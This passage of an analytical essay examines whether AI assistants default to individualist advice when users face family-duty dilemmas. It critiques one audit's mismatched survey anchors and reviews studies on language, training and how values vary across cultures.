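Kağıtçıbaşı thought that the autonomous-related self would become more common as societies with close families grew richer and more urban. Parents with pensions and savings need their children's money less, so they can allow their children more freedom, but neither parents nor children have any reason to want less affection. Vignoles and colleagues found that connection to others and self-direction are separate dimensions, which fits this scheme.

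An autonomous-related person may decide to go and still regard the parents' comfort as one of their own deepest concerns. Both replies to the eldest child can leave out this possibility. The growth reply presents closeness to the parents as an obstacle to self-direction, while the care reply can present it as settling whether to go.

### What the two sides still dispute

Supporters of self-determination theory can explain Tripathi's result by saying that Indian participants felt autonomous when they followed the obligations-oriented instructions. Tripathi's team considered this plausible but objected that it would make the theory impossible to disprove, since anyone who worked hard could be called autonomous afterwards. The objection is fair when nobody has measured whether people endorse what they are doing, and Tripathi's team had not. They asked participants whether the instructions gave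 them enough freedom and whether they felt obliged to follow them, but not whether they agreed with them. The theory is testable in studies that measure people's reasons, like the one in four countries, because those studies could fail to find the predicted link with well-being. But, as Tripathi points out, the case that autonomy matters in every culture depends mostly on such questionnaires.

Researchers also disagree about whether external and personal reasons should count against each other. In self-determination research, it is common to combine people's ratings of their reasons into a single score:

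score = 2 × integrated + identified − introjected − 2 × external

Suppose a daughter rates her reasons for looking after her parents from 1 to 5. If she gives both kinds of endorsed reason a 5 and both kinds of pressure a 1, she scores 10 + 5 − 1 − 2 = 12. If her relatives later start to insist and she gives both kinds of pressure a 5 as well, her score falls to 0. The formula then gives her the same score as someone who rates all four reasons 1 and hardly cares either way, even though her commitment to her parents hasn't changed.

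Supporters of the theory could answer that an expectation isn't always an external reason. The relatives may insist while the daughter acts entirely out of love, and she should then rate external reasons at 1. This answer works if people can tell which reasons they are acting on. Buchtel's findings suggest that in some cultures the two kinds of reason tend to strengthen together, so subtracting one rating from the other would lose much of the important information. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting the four ratings separately.

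The deepest disagreement is about whether an expectation can itself contribute something good. According to self-determination theory, a person benefits from acting on an expectation to the extent that they endorse it. Cultural psychologists such as Miller and Buchtel think that in some traditions, meeting expectations is rewarding as part of living out a role well, an idea close to Confucian role ethics. *Culture and Control* proposes that acting as part of a group can enhance a person's sense of agency as well as restrict it. Researchers could test this by comparing Indians and Americans who endorse a duty equally but whose families expect different amounts of them. If the Indians were more satisfied when their families expected more, and the Americans were not, endorsement could not be the whole explanation.

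Satisfaction is also an imperfect sign of which aims are a person's own. In the talk that Zuckerman describes, Iyengar discussed parents whose babies could survive only on life support. In France, doctors decided when to withdraw it, while in the United States the parents decided. A year later, the American parents were more likely than the French parents to express negative emotions, and some felt they had taken part in an execution. Yet none of them wanted the doctors to have decided instead. They still thought the decision was theirs to make. Similarly, an eldest child exhausted by caring for a parent may be doing what they believe in.

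### Asking what someone wants "apart from" their family

An assistant that wants to be fair to the eldest child might ask, "What do you want, apart from what your family expects?" That is a sensible question for someone who has confused an aunt's wishes with their own, but for others it leaves out part of what they want. If the eldest wants to be someone the family can rely on, they can't describe that wish without mentioning what the family relies on them for.

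The eldest may answer truthfully that they would love the job. The assistant could then conclude that growth is their deeper aim and that duty stands in its way, even though it had worded its question to exclude the duty. It would then misjudge how the user ranks the two, and the user may not notice.

It would be just as wrong to assume that Indian or Chinese users endorse whatever their families expect. The studies compare group averages, and even in Tripathi's second study more than a third of Indians thought people would respond better to freedom. Some duties are only other people's demands. A person can also come to endorse a duty because of pressure, which raises a separate problem for advisers.

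A better question is how the eldest would feel if the family were still there but the expectation disappeared. Someone who had only been doing what others demanded would probably be relieved, while someone who endorsed the duty might feel no different, or even a little lost. Many people would have mixed feelings. The eldest might be delighted if the aunt stopped calling but hurt if the parents stopped counting on them.

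## What do AI assistants assume when a user's plans conflict with family duty?

AI assistants seem to favour a user's own plans over family duty, most clearly when the user writes in English and doesn't mention a country. This tendency is weaker or absent in some languages, and it often changes when users say where they are from. The study closest to the eldest child's dilemma also tried to measure how far the advice departs from what people in each country believe, but it used the wrong survey questions for that part.

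### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

For the April 2026 audit that includes the eldest child's dilemma, Jeripity Venkata wrote ten messages in which a user describes a conflict and asks what to do. In one, a student is failing a degree their parents borrowed money to pay for. In another, a newly married woman's husband expects her to give up her career. One user faces an arranged marriage to someone they feel nothing for, and another has relatives who think seeing a therapist would shame the family. The remaining dilemmas involve an unhappy marriage, a religious event that clashes with work, a mistaken manager, a dismissive doctor and a relative who is harming other people.

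Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each message in a fresh conversation. To separate the effect of language from the effect of nationality, Jeripity Venkata used four versions:

- English, with no country named
- the country's main language, with no country named
- the country's main language, with a sentence such as "I am from India"
- English, with the same sentence

The first version was used only for the United States, and each of the other three was used for all nine other countries. With ten dilemmas and three models, this produced 840 replies.

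Two more AI models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored every reply on the audit's five-point scale, where 5 is strongly individualist and 3 is balanced. Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores and used no human raters. The two models' scores agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575, so one model's scores account for about a third of the variation in the other's.

Jeripity Venkata then subtracted an "anchor" from each score. The anchor was a World Values Survey figure meant to show how individualist people in that country are about the topic. On average, replies were 0.76 points more individualist than the anchors. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only country where replies were less individualist, by 0.43 points. Jeripity Venkata concluded that the models give Western advice to nearly everyone but rely on an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as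 group-minded.

### The wrong survey questions

The audit identifies its survey questions by number, but in the World Values Survey's seventh-wave questionnaire, four of the five numbers belong to questions on other topics.

| Question and the audit's label | Dilemmas it served for | What the survey asks |
|---|---|---|
| Q71, authority | Parents' choice of degree, mistaken manager, dismissive doctor | How much confidence people have in the government |
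| Q75, gender | Wife's career | How much confidence people have in universities |
| Q45, divorce | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| Q31, obedience | Eldest child abroad, harmful relative | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Q6, religion | Therapy, religious event | How important religion is in people's lives |

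The audit therefore judged advice to the eldest child against people's views about male executives. Germany has the most individualist anchor for this dilemma because Germans, of the ten nationalities, were the most willing to reject the statement about male executives. A German could reject that statement and still move home to nurse their mother. Either of the same survey's statements about making parents proud and caring for them in old age would have been a better anchor.

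The anchors suggest that Jeripity Venkata used the wrong data rather than just misnumbering the questions, which would have been harmless. On "authority", China scores 1.00, Germany 3.41 and Mexico 5.00. That ranking is believable for distrust in government, but it is hard to see why Mexicans would be so much readier than Germans to argue with a doctor. To check the anchors, Jeripity Venkata had GPT-4o match each dilemma to one of the five topics, and it made the same match for seven of the ten. This check could confirm that a dilemma about an unhappy marriage belongs with divorce, but it could not confirm that Q45 is about divorce.

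Even with the right questions, the subtraction would still compare scales that measure different things. Jeripity Venkata reports converting the survey answers to a scale from 1 to 5 whose ends are the lowest and highest possible answers, but China's 1.00 would then mean that every Chinese respondent had expressed a great deal of confidence in the government. The calculation more likely set the ends at the lowest- and highest-scoring countries. The difference between a judge's score and an anchor has no clear meaning, because a judge's 3 means balanced advice, while an anchor of 3 would mean only that a country lies midway between two others.

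The gap of 0.76 and the Japanese reversal therefore aren't valid as reported, and no corrected version of the audit seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The reversal comes from Japan's anchors, which average 4.1 because its respondents attached little importance to religion and were the least inclined to welcome greater respect for authority. Averaged over the three versions of the messages, replies scored 3.68 for Japan, 3.69 for Mexico and 3.65 for China, so the models gave much the same advice for all three countries. The audit therefore doesn't show that the models stereotype Japanese users as group-minded.

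The audit also names India, at +0.82, alongside Nigeria as having the largest gaps, but Russia and China both have gaps of about 1.2 in its own figures.

### What the scores still show

The judges' scores are still usable because they don't depend on the anchors. The table gives the average for each country and version of the message.

| Country and main language | No country named | Country named, main language | Country named, English |
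|---|---|---|---|
| United States (English) | 4.23 | not run | not run |
| Nigeria (English) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Germany (German) | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Brazil (Portuguese) | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Mexico (Spanish) | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Russia (Russian) | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| South Korea (Korean) | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| China (Mandarin) | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Japan (Japanese) | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
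| India (Hindi) | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |

When users named no country, the average rating was close to 4 in every language except Hindi, where the judges considered the advice roughly balanced. A Korean or Russian user got advice almost as individualist as an American did.

When no country is named, the Nigerian message is identical to the American one, so a Nigerian who writes in English and doesn't mention Nigeria gets the same default guess as an American. Jeripity Venkata told the judges which country each user came from, so they might have scored the same advice as more collectivist when they believed an Indian had asked for it. They gave the Nigerian and American replies nearly equal scores (4.17 and 4.23), which suggests that knowing the country didn't affect the scores much for Nigeria. There is no similar check for India.

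Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score by 0.4 points. Some other countries had larger effects. The English message scored 4.23 with no country named, 3.05 with India named and 4.40 with Germany named. One short sentence can therefore shift the advice by more than a point on a five-point scale, although each of these averages comes from only 30 replies. Naming the country had less consistent effects when the message was in the user's own language. It lowered the score by half a point in Spanish, made no difference in Russian and raised it slightly in Portuguese.

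Average scores also differed a great deal between dilemmas. Adding the faulty anchors back to the reported gaps gives averages of about 4.3 for the wife's career, 4.2 for the arranged marriage, 3.9 for the unhappy marriage, 3.2 for the religious event and 3.1 for the mistaken manager. The eldest child's dilemma must have averaged more than 3.3, since its gap was positive.

High scores on some dilemmas may have little to do with what an assistant assumes by default. The wife writes that she does not want to give up her career, and the user whose family opposes therapy writes that they genuinely need help, so an assistant that supports them is going by what they said. The eldest child expresses no such wish, which makes that dilemma a better test of an assistant's assumptions, but it is only one of ten.

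DeepSeek-V3 also rated how much each reply emphasised autonomy, and the average was about 4.6. Jeripity Venkata takes this as the audit's strongest sign of individualism. But the judges' instructions defined the ends of the scale only for individualism and collectivism, so a reply that praised staying at home and added "only you can decide" might well get the top score for autonomy. Supporters of self-determination theory point out that people can fulfil a duty autonomously. The rating for family orientation, 2.77, is more relevant to the eldest child and is only slightly below the middle of the scale.

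Comparisons between the models also remain valid, because Jeripity Venkata subtracted the same anchors from all three. GPT-5.4 averaged about 4.0, Claude 3.9 and Gemini 3.5. When users named their country, Claude's advice was slightly less individualist in the user's own language than in English, by 0.14 points, and Gemini's was more individualist by the same amount.

### The same question in English and Chinese

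Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) had earlier found a much clearer effect of language. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, they gave psychological tests in English and Chinese to GPT and then to ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, collecting 100 answers per test in each language. In one test, described in Dolan (2026), *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, the models chose between pairs of circles to show how close a person is to relatives or colleagues. When asked in Chinese, both models chose circles with more overlap and gave more collectivist answers on questionnaires. The researchers described the differences as medium to large by the standards of behavioural science.

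These tests resemble the self-construal questionnaires that have worked poorly for comparing countries, and a model has no relatives to feel close to. The researchers' test of advice is more relevant. They asked GPT whether an insurance company should use the slogan "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance" or "Your family's future, your promise. Our insurance". MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* reports that GPT leaned towards the family slogan in Chinese and the individual one in English.

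That could be sensible marketing advice, since a company asking in Chinese probably wants to sell insurance to Chinese speakers. But GPT recommended a different appeal based on a default guess about what the customers care about, and its only information about them was the language of the question. An eldest child who writes in Chinese might likewise get advice meant for an imagined Chinese reader.

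The effect may not hold for newer models. In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, with 30 to 60 items in each main experiment. They found almost no overall difference between English and Chinese. Only DeepSeek and Qwen answered the collectivism items differently in the two languages.

Lu's team had not released its test items, so Sun and Wang wrote their own and couldn't repeat the original experiment exactly. They also required the models to explain each answer, which may have changed the answers. In one experiment, they told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages. Lu's team had found that a similar instruction makes answers in English resemble those in Chinese, so this instruction could have hidden any effect of language. Sun and Wang's results still show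 that the original finding depends on the model and the test. Jeripity Venkata's scores for messages that named no country, 3.95 in Mandarin and 4.23 in English, also suggest that language has a small effect in recent models.

Language and stated identity can affect advice in different ways. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, took 600 real questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an online forum. Eight models answered them either in one of 12 languages other than English, or in English after an instruction to answer as a native speaker of that language. The English replies used more friendly words but showed less consideration for other people's feelings. When the models had to choose a course of action, the native-speaker instruction also made them more likely to recommend confrontation.

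For example, one user complained that her boyfriend always says "I didn't mean to" when she criticises him. GPT-5.5, answering in Korean, suggested telling him that she wanted to improve their relationship. When asked to answer in English as a Korean speaker, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility. Won and Hu had another AI model rate the tone, and didn't ask Korean speakers which reply was better. But their results mean that researchers can't find out what a model tells Korean users by asking it in English to act Korean.

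### Ten answers to every dilemma

A scale from collectivist to individualist can't represent advice that is neither. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) avoids this problem by having models choose among ten replies to each of 2,182 dilemmas. Each reply was meant to reflect the values of one of ten groups of societies, such as Nordic Europe, southern Asia or sub-Saharan Africa, but none mentioned a culture. A model with no preference would choose each group's reply about 10% of the time.

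All 17 models chose the Nordic reply most often, an average of 20.2% of the time. The average rose to 23.9% for dilemmas about family, the highest of the seven subjects. Replies representing Eastern Europe (5.6%) and the Middle East and North Africa (5.8%) were chosen least often.

The models chose the sub-Saharan African reply 11.5% of the time, slightly more often than the one for English-speaking countries (11.3%), so they didn't simply favor Western values over non-Western ones. Loyalty to one's family or group was the most common value in their explanations, appearing in 38% of them. Rahman and Salam describe the Nordic replies as egalitarian and consensus-seeking. Such a reply might suggest to the eldest child that the family meet and divide the parents' care fairly, which would be closer to a third kind of advice than to either the growth reply or the care reply.

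A meeting at which all the siblings have an equal say might not suit every family, because some families give the eldest a special position.

The test's main weakness is that an OpenAI model wrote all the replies. Reviewers confirmed that each reply would seem reasonable in the societies it represented, but a "Nordic" reply is still an AI model's idea of what Nordic people would say. The test was also entirely in English, the language in which Jeripity Venkata's unlabelled messages received the most individualist advice.

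### Are Chinese models different?

If AI assistants absorb the values of the society that makes them, users could compensate by choosing a model from a culture closer to their own. In *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) compared Western and Chinese models. They found that the Western models prioritised individualist values such as autonomy, while the Chinese models favoured relational values such as harmony. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast between GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot, with ERNIE Bot strongly favouring group harmony and obligations to society.

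Other comparisons found no such divide. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik and Xu, 2025) tested ten models against survey scores for 20 countries and found that the models matched the United States better than China, regardless of where the models were made. In Rahman and Salam's test, models from the same company tended to make similar choices, but models from the same country did not. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen fell into different groups, each alongside American models.

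A third comparison, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), helps explain why the results conflict. Nguyen and Ahmad asked 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, on subjects such as religion, abortion and respect for authority, then placed the models on a map of countries' values. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including four Chinese models, all fell in the half of the map associated with self-expression. This agrees with *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), an early study that placed five GPT models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

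But the models' exact positions were unreliable. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model as far as some countries are from each other. For 42% of model-question pairs, random variation and wording changes together outweighed the differences between models. A comparison of two models under one set of instructions could therefore easily show a cultural difference that would disappear under another set. Most of the 12 models were also small enough to run on a personal computer, and the larger assistants people use for advice may behave differently.

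This evidence doesn't show that a user in Chengdu would get better advice about ageing parents from a Chinese assistant. The comparisons mostly concern abstract values, and a preference for harmony doesn't determine whether the eldest child should stay.

### Comparing models with people

People's own choices make a better standard than national survey averages. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using samples nationally representative on characteristics such as age and education. Participants read everyday requests to a chatbot and chose between replies written to express different values. Some replies were more religious and traditional and others more secular, and some emphasised security and others self-expression.

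People's preferences varied widely in every country, but the 21 models' replies did not. In English, nearly all their replies to the same requests leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and this range covered only 41% of people's preference scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some models' replies shifted towards tradition and security, which fits Jeripity Venkata's unusually low scores for Hindi. Many Americans also preferred replies that the models seldom produced.

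Models can err in the other direction too. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models scenarios in which a person's preference conflicts with a local custom. In one, a guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. The models were more likely to accept the person's preference in Western and Latin American settings, and more likely to recommend the custom in Asian and Middle Eastern ones.

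Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do. The GPT, Llama and Qwen models chose the custom more often than these participants did, while OLMo chose the preference more often. Participants disagreed most about scenarios set in their own country, where they presumably knew people who ignore the rules.

This matters for users who name their country. If an assistant moves its advice towards duty after learning that the eldest child is Indian, it may have corrected an American default or replaced it with an Indian stereotype, and Jeripity Venkata's scores can't distinguish the two. The comparison with people makes stereotyping a real possibility, although most of these scenarios concern manners, and waiting for a host to eat is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a career. The 2023 study of GPT models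 also found that telling a model which culture to answer for failed to improve the match, or made it worse, for 19% to 29% of countries.

The eldest child's problem needs its own test, in which people from the countries concerned rate the advice. Some suitable material already exists in *CultureConverse* (2026), a set of simulated conversations for East and Southeast Asia that includes duties towards parents and careers shaped by a family's needs. Jeripity Venkata also recommends that native speakers score some of the audit's replies, to check whether the AI judges share the slant they were supposed to detect.

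### Claude in 20 languages

All these tests use questions that researchers wrote or selected. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, instead covers 309,815 real conversations in 20 languages, in which users gave three versions of Claude tasks without a single right answer. Claude itself labelled the values that appeared in each conversation, starting from a list of 3,307 that Anthropic had compiled from 700,000 earlier conversations and then merged into 339. The researchers reduced these to four scales:

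- deference to what the user wants, or caution about harm
- warmth, or rigour
- depth, or brevity
- candour about uncertainty, or getting the task done

None of the scales measures duty against self-fulfilment, so a warm reply might either encourage the eldest to take the job or praise them for staying. The four scales together capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values, so any difference in how Claude treats family duty might not appear on them.

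The results also suggest another explanation for differences in advice. After the researchers controlled for task, topic and the values users expressed, Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. It was also most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Suppose an eldest child writes in Arabic and hints that they would like to stay. A deferential assistant may agree because it tends to agree in Arabic, without assuming anything about Arab families. It might also have agreed if the user had hinted at leaving. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by sending each message twice, once with a hint in each direction.

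### Where the default guess comes from

Jeripity Venkata suggests three causes of the individualist lean, none of which the audit tested. Models learn from English text, including self-help books and relationship forums, written mostly for individualist readers. The people who rate replies during training may come mainly from individualist societies. Users in those societies may also reward advice that suits them, which later training reinforces.

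Training text plausibly affects the advice models give, but its effect is hard to isolate. It would explain why some models answer differently in different languages, since a model learns Chinese mostly from what Chinese speakers write. It explains less well why the Chinese models that answer like Western ones do so, unless they also learned a great deal from English. Kan and colleagues attribute the contrast they found to both training text and human feedback, but comparing finished models can't separate the two. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that researchers can yet infer much about training text from survey answers, because question wording affects the results at least as much. Anthropic, which knows what text it used, says it doesn't yet know which properties of that text make Claude's values vary between languages. Training the same model twice on different text and comparing the advice it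 gives would isolate the effect.

There is better evidence about the later stage of training, when developers adjust a model to give replies that people prefer. Borah and colleagues compared models before and after this stage. Llama became markedly more willing to put personal preferences above custom and Qwen slightly more, while DeepSeek and Mistral became less willing. This stage therefore doesn't always teach individualism, and its effect must depend on how each developer carries out the training.

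Zhang and colleagues tested one reason this stage can fail to correct a lean. Developers usually have a model write several replies to a request, ask people to choose the best, and train the model towards the winners. When models wrote four replies in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained at least one reply with traditional values. The researchers tried four common ways of adjusting a model with such data, and all worked poorly for teaching it traditional values or an emphasis on security. They then asked a single model to write four replies "that represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional reply to 60%, and all four methods worked much better.

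Recruiting raters from more countries would therefore not be enough. If all four draft replies tell the eldest child to take a job away from home, a rater in Lagos who thinks the eldest should stay can only choose the best-written argument for leaving. The experiment tested tradition and security rather than family duty. It also doesn't explain how a lean toward one answer began, only how it persists.

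Jeripity Venkata also suggests that Anthropic's written principles, which stress personal autonomy, contribute to Claude's scores. But the principles aren't necessary for such scores, because GPT-5.4 scored about the same and OpenAI didn't train it on them.

The third proposed cause, feedback from users, has the least evidence, though one experiment suggests how such a loop could start. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas and then rate the importance of various values. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to help with the reasoning without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other participants read a fixed list of considerations that the same models had produced.

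Those who had talked to a model then gave more weight to personal values, relative to social ones, than those who had only read the list. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, came mainly from values such as achievement, and had almost disappeared by the next task. Users who rate a reply straight after a conversation would do so before the shift fades, so they might favour advice that puts their own goals first. Nobody has tested whether they do, or whether people outside the United States respond the same way.

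An eldest child who asks an assistant only to set out the considerations could therefore come away slightly more inclined to take the job. They would do well to wait a day before answering the employer.

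## When does a wrong guess turn an internal critique into an external one?

An assistant turns an internal critique into an external one whenever it appeals to an aim it has wrongly attributed to the user. For example, it might tell the eldest child, "If you turn this job down, you'll be giving up on the person you want to become." This critique is internal if the eldest has wanted to be a surgeon since the age of nine and is about to refuse the post out of guilt. But if they have never cared much about work, it is external, because the assistant is holding them to someone else's standard.

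Every adviser makes mistakes like this. There is an argument that an assistant's mistakes also fall more heavily on some populations than on others:

1. A critique of someone's plan is internal only if that person holds the aim it appeals to.
2. When a user hasn't said what matters most, the assistant fills the gap with a default guess.
3. Any one default guess is right about more people in some populations than in others.
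4. Therefore, the same sentence is internal critique for many users in one population and external critique for many users in another, although its wording presents it as internal to all of them.

Anyone who wants to resist the conclusion has to reject one of the first three claims or show that the result does no harm.

The audits of assistants' advice suggest that they do guess at aims a user hasn't stated, and AI models can misjudge people even with far more information than one message. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had a model estimate the values of 20 people from a month of their chats with an AI companion. Compared with the participants' questionnaire answers, the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. An assistant that made the same errors about the eldest child would lean towards the growth reply.

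In Asia Times, the anthropologist Gareth Barkin describes a friend in Indonesia who asked ChatGPT how to handle a family dispute. The reply, in perfect Indonesian, was that he should put his own preferences first, speak directly and consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. The friend noticed that the advice didn't fit, but Barkin suspects that many users wouldn't.

### How external is the critique?

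If the eldest child doesn't want professional growth, an appeal to it is wholly external. If they want to grow but would put their parents first, the appeal is partly internal. Telling this second person "you'd be giving up something you want" is internal critique, but telling them "you'd be betraying yourself" is not.

A mistake about meaning can come from misreading a single word. Barkin gives the example of *malu*, an Indonesian word that people often translate as "shame". Anthropologists describe it as an awareness of one's place among other people, which someone might feel when a relative's behaviour reflects badly on the household. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini acknowledged this social side when Barkin asked them to define *malu*, but they treated it as a private emotion when a scenario merely used the word. One typical reply suggested self-reflection and building confidence. An eldest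 child who writes that they would feel *malu* if they left may be giving a reason to stay, and an assistant that helps them get over the feeling would then be mistaking that reason for an emotional problem.

These risks don't mean that assistants should stop challenging people. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people in the United States and the UK fill in a values questionnaire and then read advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the user has to choose between a promotion and more time with their children. For someone who put family first, the chatbots would reply roughly as follows:

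- Keep the family time, because being present is how you care for your children.
- Keep the family time, because it leaves you free for a bigger offer later.
- Take the promotion, because the money is how you will care for your children in the long run.

Participants most often wanted to ask the third chatbot, which used their own values to argue for the opposite choice. They picked it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the first and 29% for the second. So people seem to welcome internal critique, at least when they are reading advice. They didn't show this preference when choosing a chatbot for new tasks without seeing what it would say. The researchers worked out which option each person's values favoured rather than asking what the person would do, so the third chatbot may not always have contradicted the person's plans.

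The chatbots could argue from participants' values because a questionnaire had measured them, but an assistant meeting the eldest child for the first time has to estimate that person's values.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant tells a user, "You've always wanted to make your parents proud, and this would disappoint them." That is internal critique only if the user has this aim. In the World Values Survey, 84% of Egyptian, 29.7% of American and 5.3% of Japanese respondents strongly agreed that making their parents proud had been one of their main goals. We can use those shares as starting probabilities that a user from each country has the aim.

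Now suppose the user mentions that they have already signed the contract without telling anyone at home. Nobody has measured how much such a remark reveals, so the following figures are invented. Assume that 10% of people who have the aim would write a message like this, and 50% of people who don't, so people without the aim are five times as likely to write it. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 people in this situation in each country.

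| Country | People with the aim | Of these, write the message | People without the aim | Of these, write the message | Chance that a writer has the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 840 | 84 | 160 | 80 | 84 ÷ 164 = 51% |
| United States | 297 | 30 | 703 | 352 | 30 ÷ 382 = 8% |
| Japan | 53 | 5 | 947 | 474 | 5 ÷ 479 = 1% |

The assistant's sentence would therefore be internal critique for about half of the Egyptians who wrote this message, one in 13 of the Americans and one in 90 of the Japanese. Egypt was the country where the assistant could most safely attribute the aim before the message arrived, but afterwards a guess either way about an Egyptian user would be right only about half the time.

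Asking a question is most useful when the two possible answers are about equally likely. If the assistant always went with the likelier answer, it would misjudge 49% of these Egyptians, 8% of the Americans and 1% of the Japanese users. If users answered truthfully, asking would prevent all those errors, far more of them in Egypt.

That calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad. But an eldest child who moves abroad and then realises how much their parents' opinion meant to them may suffer far more than one who has to correct a mistaken remark. If overlooking the aim were nine times as bad as wrongly attributing it, asking would be most useful when the probability that the user holds the aim is 10%. If a wrong attribution counts as a loss of 1, asking would prevent an average loss of 0.49 per Egyptian user, 0.70 per American and 0.10 per Japanese, so the assistant would have most reason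 to ask the American.

The results also depend on who counts as having the aim. If we include everyone who agreed with the survey's statement, strongly or not, the starting shares are 99% in Egypt, 80% in the United States and 58% in Japan. After the same message, the probabilities that the person has the aim are 97%, 44% and 21%. Since people in different countries use answer scales differently, an assistant that relied on one cut-off could mistake a difference in how people answer surveys for a difference in their aims.

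### Who asks a chatbot about leaving home?

The starting figures come from national samples, but people who ask a chatbot whether to leave their families may care less about family duty than their neighbours do. If so, a default guess that favours growth could suit them quite well.

The evidence on who these people are doesn't clearly support that. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six Western European countries, 29% of whom had used a chatbot for emotional support. Among these users, 58% were aged 25 to 44, compared with 21% of non-users. Users also tended to have more education and higher social status, which fits the picture of an ambitious person who wants to get away. But they were also more likely to be religious and to be married or have a partner, which fits it less well. Family and caregiving was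 one of the five main topics in the recent messages users shared about well-being and relationships.

It isn't clear whether sons or daughters are more likely to ask. The Oxford Internet Institute found that women used chatbots for personal and emotional support more than men did, while Amat-Lefort and colleagues found no significant difference. Families often expect different things of sons and daughters, so the answer could affect an assistant's guess. We can't learn much from either survey about people in Cairo or Jakarta.

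We may learn more about what matters to someone from their decision to ask for advice than from their age or education. In an earlier analysis of conversations with Claude, Anthropic found that people seeking interpersonal advice were often at a turning point, such as a career move. An eldest child who felt no duty to their parents, or felt nothing else, could decide whether to take a job abroad without asking. One who asks is probably torn, which suggests that their parents matter to them.

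If so, the invented ratio in the worked example could be in the wrong direction. Suppose someone who wants to make their parents proud is instead five times as likely to send the message as someone who doesn't. The probabilities become 96% in Egypt, 68% in the United States and 22% in Japan, so the assistant's best guess about the American reverses. An assistant therefore can't treat a national percentage as the probability for the person writing to it.

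The objection doesn't defeat the argument, because it depends only on users differing from place to place. They could all be alike if chatbots attracted the same sort of person everywhere, but that seems unlikely. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries volunteered to be interviewed by an AI in December 2025. Even in this self-selected group, hopes varied by region. Users in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia were more drawn to starting businesses, while those in North America were more drawn to managing the demands of daily life.

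### What if almost everyone holds both aims?

Concern for family and the wish to direct one's own life both rank high in nearly every country, so most users hold both the aim in the care reply and the aim in the growth reply. This is a good objection to any claim that assistants constantly appeal to aims their users lack altogether. The main worry is then that assistants may misjudge which aim a user ranks higher.

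In Anthropic's interviews, East Asian users were more likely than users in any other region to want AI to help with personal transformation (19%) and financial independence (15%). Many of them tied financial independence to family obligations, including one Korean user who needed money to care for their parents in retirement. An assistant that classed this user's ambition as self-fulfilment would correctly identify what the user wanted but not why.

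An internal critic can show that two aims conflict, but this doesn't establish which one should give way. Stahl (2013), in *What is Immanent Critique?*, points out that when people's actions don't match their standards, the mismatch doesn't determine which they should change. Stahl was writing about whole societies, but the same is true of the eldest. If an assistant shows that leaving conflicts with their belief that family comes first, they could stay, or they could decide that family doesn't always come first. An assistant that then calls one of the aims "deeper" is adding its own claim, which may rest on a default guess without anyone noticing.

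A defender of assistants might also say that the first step of the argument is too strict. Williams argues that people can have reasons they don't yet recognise. In *Internal and external reasons*, he describes someone who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol, believing the petrol is gin. Telling this person what is in the bottle serves the aim they already have. An assistant can do the same for an eldest child who wrongly believes their parents' town has no home carers, and it doesn't need a theory of that person's deeper aims to do so.

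Williams also allowed that people can gain or lose a desire by imagining more vividly what something would be like. An assistant could ask the eldest to imagine being abroad on an ordinary Tuesday when their father has a fall. If the eldest then finds that they care more than they had thought, the critique was internal. But the assistant couldn't know this in advance. Williams says that people who seem to be giving someone an external reason are often making an "optimistic internal reason claim", and an assistant that tells the eldest "deep down, you want this" is making the same kind of claim.

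### Can't the user just say no?

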